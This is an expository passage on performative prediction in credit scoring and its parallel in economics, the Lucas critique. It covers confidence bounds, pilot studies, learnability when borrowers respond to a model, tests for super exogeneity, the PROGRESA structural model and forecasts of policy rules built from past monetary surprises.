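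Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, argue that none of the big applications of performative prediction justify measuring the population's sensitivity by changes in the model's parameters. They assume instead that the population shifts in proportion to the change in predictions, and they use a stricter measure of distance between populations. In many applications, they add, people respond to the decisions based on predictions, so sensitivity to decisions might be more realistic. They leave that case to future work.

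A lender that compares two models' predictions only on past applicants can miss differences in the incentives the models create. If two features always moved together in the past data, a model that relies on one may give every past applicant the same score as a model that relies on the other. But if one feature is much easier to manipulate, applicants would have different incentives under each model.

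### Ruling out models without deploying them

A lender that has deployed several models can use each model's data to calculate a range for an untried candidate, then keep only the values that fall within every range. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the result performative confidence bounds.

Suppose again that L = 1 and ε = 0.1. Each model has one parameter, which is 0 for model A, 1 for model B and 0.4 for model C. The lender has deployed A and B but not C.

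| Source of the data | C's loss on these data | Distance from C | Range for C's performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A deployed | 0.230 | 0.4 | 0.190 to 0.270 |
| Model B deployed | 0.260 | 0.6 | 0.200 to 0.320 |

C's performative risk must be between 0.200 and 0.270. If B's measured risk is 0.170, the lender can discard C without deploying it. More generally, Jagadeesan and colleagues discard any model whose lower bound is above another model's upper bound.

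The method provides more information from each deployment than a search that records only how well each deployed model performed. With such a search, the lender can't infer anything about nearby models without also assuming a limit on how fast the loss changes with the parameters. Jagadeesan and colleagues don't need this assumption, because the lender can run any candidate on the records it has collected. If ε were zero, the lender could compare every model using data from a single deployment, apart from sampling error.

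In each phase, their full algorithm spreads trial models across the region still under consideration, deploys them long enough to estimate the risks within a set margin of error, and discards the models it can rule out. The next phase halves that margin. The algorithm sometimes deploys a model already known to be poor because the resulting data are informative about better models nearby, so a lender or benefits agency using it would sometimes apply a poor model to real people.

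With more rounds of deployment, the final model's performative risk approaches the lowest possible, but the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. After T rounds, the upper bound on the excess risk is roughly proportional to T^(−1/(d+2)), where d reflects how many near-optimal models the algorithm has to tell apart and is at most the number of parameters. For a credit score with eight weights, d could be as high as 8, and halving the bound would then take about 1,000 times as many rounds.

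The algorithm also needs L and ε as inputs. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) presents methods that can run without assuming a limit on sensitivity, but their performance guarantees require that assumption.

### When a pilot confirms a model that later fails

An organisation might try to avoid these assumptions by piloting the candidate model on a small group before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a pilot can establish when both the pilot group and the wider population may respond to the model.

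In the worst case, the pilot group responds to the predictions by fulfilling them, so the model looks accurate, but the wider population responds in a way that makes them wrong. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a route-planning app that a company tests on selected drivers in San Francisco and then releases to the whole Bay Area. The San Francisco drivers might trust the app and act as it predicts, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite.

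Their bounds therefore include the effect of the response twice. Suppose the model would have a loss of 0.20 if nobody responded, and the response can change the loss by up to 0.03 in either direction. The pilot could then have a loss of 0.17 and the full release a loss of 0.23, a difference of 0.06.

Rodemann and colleagues assume less about how people respond to predictions than most work on strategic behaviour does. They bound the size of the response partly by the share of people in the pilot whose records change after the predictions. They use this share, with a margin for sampling error, to estimate how many people in the wider population will respond. The estimate is reasonable if the organisation chose the pilot group at random. It could be wrong if, for example, an employment agency tested the model only in Bavaria and job seekers elsewhere in Germany respond more often.

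Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records, which job centres could use to assign training to people at high risk of long-term unemployment. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3.0%) had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. The researchers treat these changes as responses to predictions, although some would presumably have happened anyway.

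For a model retrained on the changed records, they report with 95% confidence that its log loss on the original population exceeds its training loss by at most about 0.3. Of this, 0.01 comes from sampling and 0.29 from people's responses. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a log loss of 0.69, so 0.3 is a wide margin. The bound may also be too low, because their stated formula and constants seem to give about 0.9 for the responses alone. They describe the exercise as a "mere illustration", because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

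In a second exercise, which covers responses in both the sample and the population, Rodemann and colleagues simulate giving training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 people, starting with those at highest predicted risk. They assume that everyone who receives training finds work. The bound rises as more people are trained, which they interpret as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. By their formula, the part of the bound due to responses is 5.6 when 1% receive training and about 40 when half do, which is far too large to certify a model. The rise is in the worst-case bound, and the exercise does not measure any actual loss of accuracy.

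Rodemann and colleagues conclude from the theory that an organisation that has retrained its model several times during a pilot should release the version it fitted before anyone responded, and use the later rounds only to estimate how many people respond. Each round of retraining weakens the guarantee because it fits the model more closely to the pilot group's responses, which the wider population may not share. The initial version therefore has the best guarantee, but a retrained model may perform better if the wider population responds in the same way as the pilot group.

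### Learning from old data when the response is known

The bounds are wide because they allow for any response up to a certain size. A lender that knows how people will respond can do much better. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a lender able to simulate the response in enough detail can find a nearly optimal model without deploying anything.

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) examines when data collected before deployment are enough for PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A set of models is PAC-learnable if some algorithm, with enough data, is very likely to return a model whose error is close to the lowest in the set. The paper applies this standard to the error after deployment, although the algorithm is given only data from before it.

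They mainly study models that make yes-or-no predictions, where the response changes the outcome. If q is a person's original probability of default, deployment changes it to

- a₁q + a₂ if the model predicts default
- a₃q + a₄ if the model predicts repayment

The four constants describe the response and are the same for everyone. If they are known, the algorithm can use the old records to calculate each model's error after deployment and choose the model with the lowest error. Kirev and colleagues prove that this works for any set of models that is PAC-learnable in the ordinary sense.

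For example, suppose that 48% of a group would default on ordinary terms. An ordinary classifier would predict repayment for all of them, because that is wrong 48% of the time, while predicting default is wrong 52% of the time. Now suppose that a prediction of default leads to a higher interest rate, with a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 0.1, while a prediction of repayment changes nothing. Predicting default raises the default rate to 0.9 × 48% + 10% = 53.2%, so the prediction is now wrong only 46.8% of the time. The algorithm would therefore predict default, lowering its error by causing more borrowers to default.

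More data can't make up for not knowing the constants. Suppose the lender knows only a range for each of the four constants, and the widths of the ranges add up to w. Kirev and colleagues show that for any algorithm there are cases where its error exceeds the lowest possible by at least w/4, with probability at least one half, however much data it has. If the lender knows each constant to within 0.05 either way, w is 0.4 and the excess can be ten percentage points.

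The results also cover some responses that change people's features, under three conditions:

- The new population contains no kinds of record that were absent from the old one.
- No kind of record becomes more than a fixed number of times as common.
- The change in how common a record is depends only on the record itself and the model's prediction for it.

The algorithm can then weight each old record by how common such records will become. The first condition fails if a new model attracts a kind of borrower the lender has never seen. The third fails if people respond to how the model works, not just to their own predictions. The algorithm also needs the weights, which it can't estimate from data collected under a single incumbent model.

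Kirev and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including a public one on credit scoring. They simulated the responses and gave the algorithm the constants that governed them. The method performed about as well as ordinary training when responses were weak, and its advantage grew as they became stronger. In the most extreme cases its accuracy approached 100%, because the simulated response made some outcomes certain and the algorithm learned to predict them. The experiments show the benefit of knowing the response, but not how a lender could learn it.

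The assumed form of the response can also be wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Lin and Zrnic (2024) that splits the excess risk of a model chosen in this way into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The other comes from describing the response incorrectly, and more data does not remove it. An imperfect description may still be worth using when data are scarce, because methods that assume little about the response improve slowly as data are added.

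## The Lucas critique

Economists argued about how to evaluate untried policies long before machine-learning researchers did. By the early 1970s they relied on large econometric models, systems of equations fitted to a country's past data on income, prices, investment and so on. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that these models could not show what a new policy would do, however well they had forecast under the old one. Economists now call this the Lucas critique.

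### Behaviour that depends on the policy

Lucas summarised the models in one equation:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

Here yₜ describes the economy in period t, xₜ contains the policy variables and other outside influences, and eₜ is a random shock. The parameters θ describe how people behave, such as what share of an extra dollar households spend, so θ does not stand for a candidate model here. Economists estimated θ from past data, then compared policies by changing x in the equation while keeping θ fixed.

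Lucas objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A household's spending depends on the income it expects, and a firm's investment depends on the taxes it expects to pay. If a new policy alters how taxes change over time, and people notice, they will forecast taxes differently and make different decisions. Keeping θ fixed means assuming that they go on forecasting as before.

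Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule, a standing rule that links an authority's actions to what it observes. For example, λ might be how far a central bank raises interest rates for each point of inflation. Changing λ changes both the policy variables x and how people respond to them. The standard simulations included only the change in x.

Lucas compares the true parameters before a policy change with the true parameters after it, so his critique applies even when there is no estimation error. More data from the old regime would only give a more precise estimate of the θ that held before the change.

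Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but did not think this made them reliable for evaluating policy. Forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and adjusted the intercepts when recent errors ran in one direction. These habits make sense if θ drifts over time. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott modeled this drift as a random step in θ each period. Under their model, forecasts for the next quarter can be accurate even though the uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is unlimited.

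### A household that spends its permanent income

A simple example shows how large the error can be. A household's permanent income is the constant yearly income that has the same present value as the income it expects to receive. Suppose that the household spends exactly this amount, and that shocks to its income persist at rate ρ. An extra unit of income this year then raises expected income by ρ next year, ρ² the year after, and so on. At an interest rate of r, the present value of the extra income is

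1 + ρ/(1+r) + ρ²/(1+r)² + … = (1+r)/(1+r−ρ)

A constant income of one unit a year, starting now, has a present value of (1+r)/r. Dividing the first value by the second gives the increase in permanent income, and therefore in spending:

r/(1+r−ρ)

With r = 0.05, the response depends on ρ as follows.

| Persistence of income shocks, ρ | Extra spending per extra unit of income |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
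| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Suppose that the household's income has varied mainly because of short-lived tax rebates, with ρ = 0.5. An economist who regresses its spending on its income finds a coefficient of 0.091, and the equation fits perfectly. The government then switches to longer-lasting tax changes, with ρ = 0.95. For a tax cut of $1,000, the equation predicts an extra $91 of spending in the first year, but the household spends an extra $500. The equation misses 82% of the response. No test on held-out data from before the change could have revealed the problem.

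In this example λ is ρ, and θ(λ) is r/(1+r−ρ). The size of the error depends on where along this curve the policy changes ρ. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 changes the coefficient by only 0.04, while raising it from 0.95 to 1 changes it by 0.50.

The fitted equation is a reduced-form model, which describes relations observed under past policy, whereas the formula is a structural model, which describes how people decide and is meant to hold when policy changes. An economist who knew the formula could work out r from the first regime and then predict the response in the second. Econometricians' main ways of addressing the critique build on this idea.

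### Lucas's three examples

Lucas's consumption example also uses permanent income, but the household cannot tell which changes in its income will last. It forecasts income from a weighted average of past income, with weights that suit the shocks it has experienced. If the government announces a permanent tax cut, permanent income rises by the full amount at once, and spending rises with it. An equation fitted to the household's past behaviour predicts a gradual rise, because it counts only part of the first payment as permanent. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a weight of 0.3 on current income, it predicts only about a third of the true first-year effect. This error fades, but Lucas shows that it can be permanent if the extra income grows every year.

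John Taylor (2013) examines the opposite case, a temporary payment, in *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*. In a regression on US data from 2000 to 2008, consumption rose in the same month by about 5 cents per dollar of the 2008 tax rebates, compared with 21 cents per dollar of other disposable income. An equation fitted to ordinary income would therefore have overstated the immediate effect of the rebates. The evidence is weak because each estimate has a standard error of more than 5 cents, and adding the price of oil to the regression changes the estimates to 8 and 19 cents.

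The second example is a tax credit for investment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax policy affects firms' equipment purchases, implicitly treating every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight recessions wants firms to regard it as temporary, so that they buy equipment before it ends. Lucas modelled a credit that switches on and off at random, with probabilities that firms know. At a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, switching on a credit that usually lasts one year and returns after five raises firms' desired capital stock about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. If the credit came and went every other year, the ratio would be about 7, partly because firms would put off purchases whenever it was off. Lucas expected the first ratio to be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays in investment.

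The third example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is low and output is high. In Lucas's model, producers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each producer partly mistakes this for a rise in the relative price of its own product, and produces more. Output therefore exceeds its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

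output gap = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%, which is also what people expect. A regression on these data gives an output gap of 0.5 × inflation − 1. A policymaker might conclude that 6% inflation would keep output 2% above normal. But once people expect 6%, the intercept falls from −1 to −3, and output returns to normal on average. The slope, b, also falls if inflation becomes more volatile, because producers then attribute more of any price change to general inflation and respond less.

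Lucas thought economists could hope to predict how people would respond to a policy rule if the authority had announced it and people understood it. If the authority instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, people learn about the new policy gradually, and θ changes in ways that economists can't predict.

### How θ(λ) compares with the distribution map

The distribution map D(θ) gives the population that results from deploying a model θ, while Lucas's function θ(λ) gives the behaviour that results from a policy rule λ. The shared notation is confusing because θ is the cause in D(θ) and the effect in θ(λ). Both functions imply that a good fit under one model or policy rule does not carry over to another.

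Lucas's households respond to taxes, and an economist can revise a forecasting equation without affecting them. A lender, by contrast, acts on its model's predictions, so the model both describes borrowers and is part of the policy they face. Refitting the model to describe them better also changes the policy.

Expectations about the future are central to Lucas's argument but absent from the basic distribution map. Households can change their spending when a tax change is announced, before it takes effect, and the effect of a tax cut depends on how long people expect it to last. In the basic map, people's behavior depends only on the model now in use. This leaves out cases such as loan applicants who expect the lender to replace its model next month and so have little reason to spend a year building the kind of record that the current model scores highly.

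Lucas also derives θ(λ) from a theory of how people make decisions, which in the household example gives a value of θ for a policy nobody has tried. The distribution map requires no such theory, so it covers deliberate responses, mistakes, and effects that involve no choice, such as a default by a borrower who can't afford a higher interest rate. But for the same reason, the map alone doesn't predict how an untried model will change the distribution, and a limit on sensitivity only bounds the size of that change.

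The data also differ. Macroeconomists usually study national totals, and a country changes its policy rule only a few times in a century. Thirty years of quarterly data contain 120 observations, perhaps all from one regime. A lender may have records on many thousands of individuals, and it can use two models at the same time on different applicants. But if it has used only one model, all those records come from a single regime. Default models have also failed when lenders' incentives changed, so the people whose behaviour changes need not be the ones being scored.

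### Earlier versions

Lucas wrote that nearly everything in his paper was already implicit in the work of Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and that the founders of econometrics, Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen in particular, had anticipated most of his criticisms. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version by Ragnar Frisch, who argued in 1938 that structural change would seriously undermine Tinbergen's models. Frisch proposed looking instead for "autonomous" relations, which continue to hold when other parts of the economy change.

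Trygve Haavelmo discussed the problem in 1944, Marschak in 1953 and Tinbergen in 1956. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, these economists thought it mattered for evaluating policy in particular cases. Lucas made the stronger claim that any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models. Much of the later dispute was about how large those changes are.

### The Keynesian reply

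Lucas's main targets were Keynesian economists, who had built most of the large models. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that these economists generally accepted the logic of the critique but doubted its practical importance. Edmond Malinvaud argued that people take account of policy changes only when they are directly affected, and that Lucas's small models had shown only a possibility. Stanley Fischer wrote in 1983 that the critique's importance should have been "demonstrated rather than asserted". Lucas had already written to Fischer that there was "a mountain of evidence", but Fischer replied that this evidence was only a set of examples.

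Younger Keynesians tested the critique. Alan Blinder related US inflation to its own past values, using data from 1955 to 1987, a period that included the high inflation of the 1970s. If people had changed how they forecast inflation, the coefficients on past inflation should have shifted, but Blinder found no statistically significant change.

Olivier Blanchard's 1984 study examined a more definite change of policy. Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, and that October the Fed tightened policy and began to target the money supply instead of interest rates. Blanchard started with a Phillips curve from a large commercial model, as estimated by its builders in 1978, and re-estimated it by adding one year of data at a time. The coefficients barely changed, at least until 1982. But an equation from the Fed's own model, linking long-term and short-term interest rates,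 did shift.

Blanchard wrote that the Phillips curve may have stayed stable either because people had not changed how they formed expectations or because expectations had little effect on wage inflation. The difference between the two equations suggests that the critique can matter for one relation and not for another under the same change of policy. Bond traders have strong reasons to follow the central bank closely, while many wages change only once a year.

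Larger changes of regime have produced clearer evidence for the critique. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied annual data from 1857 for the United Kingdom and from 1892 for the United States. They found sizeable and statistically significant shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of price inflation changed. The two main shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system, which had tied currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold.

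### Testing for super exogeneity

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard gave such tests a more formal basis in 1983 with the concept of super exogeneity. Hendry and Santos explain in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (2010) that the concept requires that an economist can estimate the equation of interest without also modelling how its explanatory variable arises, and that the equation's parameters stay the same when the process behind that variable changes.

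An economist would apply the test to the household by fitting one model to income and another to spending given income. If the income process changed but the spending equation did not, the critique would not apply to that equation for that change. In the example, the spending coefficient rises from 0.09 to 0.50, so income is not super exogenous. Hendry and Santos add that no relation can be invariant to every possible change, so a claim of super exogeneity always refers to a particular class of changes.

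Early surveys of the evidence were unfavourable to the critique. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also report that super-exogeneity tests refuted it for UK money demand and that numerous other studies had refuted it for other relations. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found that support for the critique disappeared when models with questionable specifications were discounted.

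### Whether the tests could have found it

These results are informative only if the tests would have detected a shift that had occurred. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique was quantitatively important and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples.

Hendry and Santos show that changes in a model's coefficients are much harder to detect when they leave the variables' long-run averages the same. They simulated 100 observations of two related variables and, after the 75th, made large changes to every coefficient while keeping those averages the same. A Chow test, which checks whether an equation's coefficients differ between two periods, detected the change less than 15% of the time. When they made a much smaller change to the intercepts alone, which moved the long-run averages, the test detected it almost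 every time. A rise in ρ that leaves the household's average income unchanged is the kind of change that the test usually missed.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked whether the shifts might also be small. He simulated a US economy in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule, with 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one. The rules came from three published estimates of how the Fed's behaviour had changed. He then fitted equations that used only past data and applied a Chow test at the known date of the change. The test had a 5% chance of rejecting stability if nothing had changed. Across the versions of the economy, the median rejection rate was 6% and the highest was 16%.

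The test's weakness only partly explains the low rejection rates, because the average coefficients also changed little from one rule to another. Rudebusch concludes that the equations were relatively insensitive to significant changes in policy. This corresponds to moving along a flat part of the curve in the household example. The result depends on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that response, the highest rejection rate rose to 45%.

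Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same period, partly because they represented the Fed's policy before 1980 differently. Two of the early rules available to Rudebusch raised interest rates by less than one point per point of inflation. This would have made the simulated economy unstable, so Rudebusch increased the response to 1.1 points. Lubik and Surico kept a weak response, which in their model allows many equilibria and makes inflation and output more volatile. Switching to a stronger rule reduces that volatility.

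The usual Chow test assumes that an equation's errors have the same variance before and after a policy change. Lubik and Surico show that when the variance falls, the test often misses a change in the coefficients. After allowing for the change in variance, they found that the critique mattered in both simulated and actual US data. The earlier failures to reject stability are therefore weak evidence that the equations were stable. Still, the small coefficient changes Rudebusch found are a reason to doubt that every policy shift has a large effect.

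A structural model, which is based on people's decisions, remains stable when policy changes only if it describes those decisions correctly. Estrella and Fuhrer, two Federal Reserve economists, found that some forward-looking models may be less stable than backward-looking ones that fit the data better.

Rudebusch also warns that an equation that remained stable under past policy changes may be unsuitable for evaluating a rule outside the range of those policies. Similarly, if a lender's past models were all alike and its applicants behaved almost identically under each, the lender could infer little about how they would respond to a very different model.

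## How econometricians evaluate an untried policy

After the Lucas critique, economists still had to advise governments on policy changes. In *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Heckman and Vytlacil (2005) distinguish three tasks this involves, each of which has a counterpart for a lender: evaluating a policy already in place, forecasting its effects in a new environment, and predicting the effects of a policy that nobody has tried.

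| Task | The lender's version |
|---|---|
| Judge a past policy | How many defaults did the incumbent cause or prevent? |
| Carry a policy to a new setting | How would the incumbent perform in a region where the lender has never worked? |
| Forecast an untried policy | What would the candidate's performative risk be? |

Because a held-back test measures only offline risk, it answers none of these questions.

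### Matching the evidence to the decision

Economists often judge a past policy by comparing people who received it with similar people who did not, ideally in a randomised trial. Heckman and Vytlacil point out that this requires few assumptions about behaviour because the question is narrow. Using the same methods to forecast a new policy requires assumptions much like those of structural models.

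Jacob Marschak made the related point in 1953 that an economist needs to estimate only what a particular decision requires, which may be much less than a full model of behaviour. Economists now call this Marschak's maxim. A lender that wants to add one percentage point to every borrower's interest rate has to know how such a rise affects repayment and how many customers it drives away, but not why. If the lender instead wants to score rent payments for the first time, it needs to know how applicants would respond to an incentive they have never faced, which is hard to work out without some theory of how they behave. Econometricians' answers to the Lucas critique differ mainly in how much theory of this kind they need.

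### Predicting a school subsidy

Structural estimation uses the most theory. Heckman and Vytlacil give the example of charging tuition where nobody has ever paid it. If students treat a dollar of tuition like a dollar of some other cost that already varies, an economist can estimate how they respond to that cost and use the result to forecast their response to tuition.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, applied this idea to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme, and checked the forecast against an experiment. They published the final version as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), but the figures below come from the 2003 version. PROGRESA began in 1997 and paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos for third grade to 255 pesos for a girl in ninth grade.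 The experiment randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the subsidy and 186 to a comparison group. Payments began in autumn 1998.

The earlier data contained no variation in the direct cost of school, so Todd and Wolpin used variation in children's wages, which a family gives up when a child attends school. Suppose the parents earn 12,000 pesos a year, their child could earn 8,000, and the subsidy is 2,000. The family has 14,000 pesos if the child goes to school and 20,000 if the child works. A family without a subsidy faces the same choice if the parents earn 14,000 and the child could earn 6,000. If school and work are the only options, and families care only about total income, the second family's choice shows what the first would do.

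In Todd and Wolpin's full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child will study, work or stay at home, taking into account the effects on later years. Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to families in the comparison villages and to families in the subsidy villages before payments began. They then added the subsidy to each family's budget and solved the decision problem again. The table gives attendance rates for children aged 12 to 15 in 1998, in per cent.

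| | Girls, actual | Girls, predicted | Boys, actual | Boys, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison villages | 66.5 | 61.8 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Subsidy villages | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Difference | 7.9 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

The model predicts attendance in the subsidy villages to within a percentage point, although its builders used no data from families receiving the subsidy. But it underestimates attendance in the comparison villages, so it overstates the difference between the two groups of villages by about five points for both girls and boys. The predictions for the subsidy villages are accurate partly because the model's errors offset each other.

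Todd and Wolpin calculate the predicted effect differently, by subtracting actual attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. The predicted effects are 6.4 to 10.1 points for girls and 7.7 to 10.8 for boys, depending on the group and year. The experimental estimates are 7.9 to 11.5 points for girls and 3.1 to 6.8 for boys, depending on the comparison. They conclude that the model forecast the programme's effect accurately, though better for girls than for boys.

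The experiment is too imprecise to settle how good the model is. These figures cover only families without land, with about 180 to 260 children in each cell of the table. By a rough calculation, the actual differences have standard errors of more than four points, even before allowing for similarities among children in the same village. Todd and Wolpin also note that when they include families with land, the experimental effects for boys are larger and similar to those for girls.

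A good enough model can predict the effects of policies that the experiment didn't test. Todd and Wolpin simulated a subsidy paid only for grades six to nine, at 1.43 times the original rates. It cost slightly less per family than the original subsidy and raised the gain in average schooling by about a quarter. An unconditional payment of 5,000 pesos a year produced only about a fifth of the original gain, at nine times the cost. These simulations hold children's wages fixed. If the programme took so many children out of work that wages rose by 25%, the gain in schooling from the original subsidy would shrink by 15% for girls and 31% for boys.

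### Why leave the treated group out

In a 2023 survey, *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin explain why they fitted the model without the treated families. Researchers often revise a structural model until it fits their data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for the model. Because of the randomisation, the treated and untreated groups differ only in the subsidy, so a poor forecast for the treated group reveals a problem with the model. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* accepts that this method is intuitively appealing but argues that it lacks a good theoretical basis and is easily shown to be suboptimal. A researcher who trusted the model's form would get better estimates by using all the data. As a compromise, Todd and Wolpin suggest testing the model on one group and then refitting it to both.

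Researchers can also test a structural model on a past change of policy. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) fitted models of retirement to a firm's records from before 1982, when it offered a one-off bonus to older workers who left. Their structural model forecast the effect of the bonus better than a standard statistical model did. A lender could similarly fit a model of borrowers' responses to data from before it last changed its scoring model, then use it to predict what happened after the change. Accurate predictions would be good evidence about similar changes, but weaker evidence about a candidate scoring model that rewards different features.

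The match with lending is imperfect because loan applicants rarely know how many points a feature is worth, while Mexican families could know exactly what they would receive for sending a child to school. A structural model of applicants' responses therefore also has to describe what they believe about the score and how they learn about it, and the lender may have no data on either.

A more flexible predictor does not remove the need for structure. Machine-learning researchers build "world models", which are often neural networks that learn from past sequences how a system moves from one state to the next. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained such networks on data simulated from DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, the standard structural models in macroeconomics. The networks predicted familiar states well, but under extreme shocks their errors were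 up to about 40 times as large.

Xu then trained the same networks on the same amount of simulated data, but included rare shocks and alternative policy rules. This reduced the error by a factor of 10 to 280 where a new rule moved the economy into unfamiliar states. There was less room for improvement where the rule kept the economy within a narrower range than before, because the original networks already did fairly well there. The new training data came from the same structural models that Xu used as the truth in the tests, so the experiment shows the benefit of having a correct structural model. Xu notes that such models are brittle when they are wrong.

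### Changes too small to notice

An economist can also use a model fitted under one policy regime to evaluate only those changes that people would not recognise as a new regime. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, study an economy in which policy switches at random between low and high money growth. People can't observe the regime, so they infer it from the central bank's actions.

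Leeper and Zha divide the effect of an intervention into two parts. The direct effect is what happens if people's beliefs about the regime stay the same. The expectations-formation effect comes from changes in those beliefs, which are the concern of the Lucas critique. A model fitted under a single regime captures only the direct effect, so its forecasts are reliable when the expectations-formation effect is small.

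To judge whether an intervention is modest, Leeper and Zha compare its direct effect with the effects of the central bank's ordinary surprises:

modesty statistic = direct effect of the intervention / standard deviation of ordinary direct effects

If the statistic is well below 2 in absolute value, the intervention looks like normal variation, and people have little reason to think the regime has changed.

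Suppose the central bank's monthly surprises have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 in the present regime, but would average 2 in a looser one. People initially think there is a 1% chance that the bank has switched to the looser regime, and they update this belief by Bayes' rule. For simplicity, suppose also that each surprise has the same effect on the outcome six months after the start, and that the regime does not switch again.

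| Surprises over six months | Modesty statistic | Belief in a new regime after one month | Belief after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in the first month, then 0 | 1.2 | 36% | Almost 0% |
| 1.5 every month | 3.7 | 3% | 80% |

A large policy surprise causes some alarm, but people dismiss it when policy returns to normal. A series of smaller surprises convinces them that policy has changed, even though each is unremarkable on its own. Leeper and Zha likewise find that a small, persistent intervention is more likely to make a fitted model unreliable than a large, brief one.

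Applying the method to post-war US data, they find that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, yet large enough to matter to its decisions. A high statistic is only a warning, because if the two regimes are similar, believing in the wrong one has little effect on behaviour. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, describe an intervention that may not be modest. They calculated the interest rates that would best have stabilised the US economy from 2006. Enforcing those rates through surprises would have required large surprises for several periods in a row, and they doubt that people would have kept being surprised.

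For a lender, the equivalent is a small update to the incumbent model. The error bound based on sensitivity also favours small updates. Leeper and Zha add a different reason, that people who do not notice a new regime keep making decisions in the same way.

Even a modest update can change outcomes. An extra half point of interest may cause some borrowers to default whether or not they notice a change in the lender's policy. Leeper and Zha estimate such direct effects from past variation and include them in the forecast. An ordinary offline test leaves them out. Frequent retraining can also resemble the second row of the table if every monthly update moves the model in the same direction.

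The match is also weaker because applicants can learn from more than their own experience. A broker who handles hundreds of applications can detect a change that no single applicant would notice. If the lender announces that it has started to count rent payments, applicants know at once, even if those payments carry little weight.

### Building a new rule from past surprises

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) show how to forecast the effects of a new policy rule without specifying a full structural model. They use policy shocks, which are departures from the central bank's existing rule. Economists already had methods for estimating the effects of such shocks.

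Suppose that after some disturbance, such as a rise in the price of oil, inflation is 3 and the interest rate is 1 under the existing rule. Past data show that a surprise of one unit raises the interest rate by 1 and lowers inflation by 0.5. An economist wants to know what would have happened under a different rule, in which the interest rate equals 0.8 times inflation. Let s be the size of the surprise that makes the new rule hold:

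1 + s = 0.8 × (3 − 0.5s)

The solution is s = 1, which gives an interest rate of 2 and inflation of 2.5. In line with Marschak's maxim, the economist needed to know only the effects of the surprise to make the decision, not how households and firms make decisions or even what the existing rule was.

The calculation assumes that people respond only to current and expected future interest rates, not to the reason for them. If the rate is 2%, firms and households behave the same way whether a rule or a surprise produced it. McKay and Wolf show that many standard macroeconomic models have this property.

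With more than one period, people's expectations about the new rule also matter. Suppose inflation would be 3 and the interest rate 1 in each of two periods. A surprise in either period has the same effects as before, and only in that period. If the central bank instead announces in the first period that it will raise the second period's rate by one unit, inflation falls by 0.5 in the second period and, because people prepare for the change, by 0.35 in the first.

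| Method | Rate, period 1 | Inflation, period 1 | Rate, period 2 | Inflation, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A surprise in each period | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A surprise now and an announcement about period 2 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.5 |

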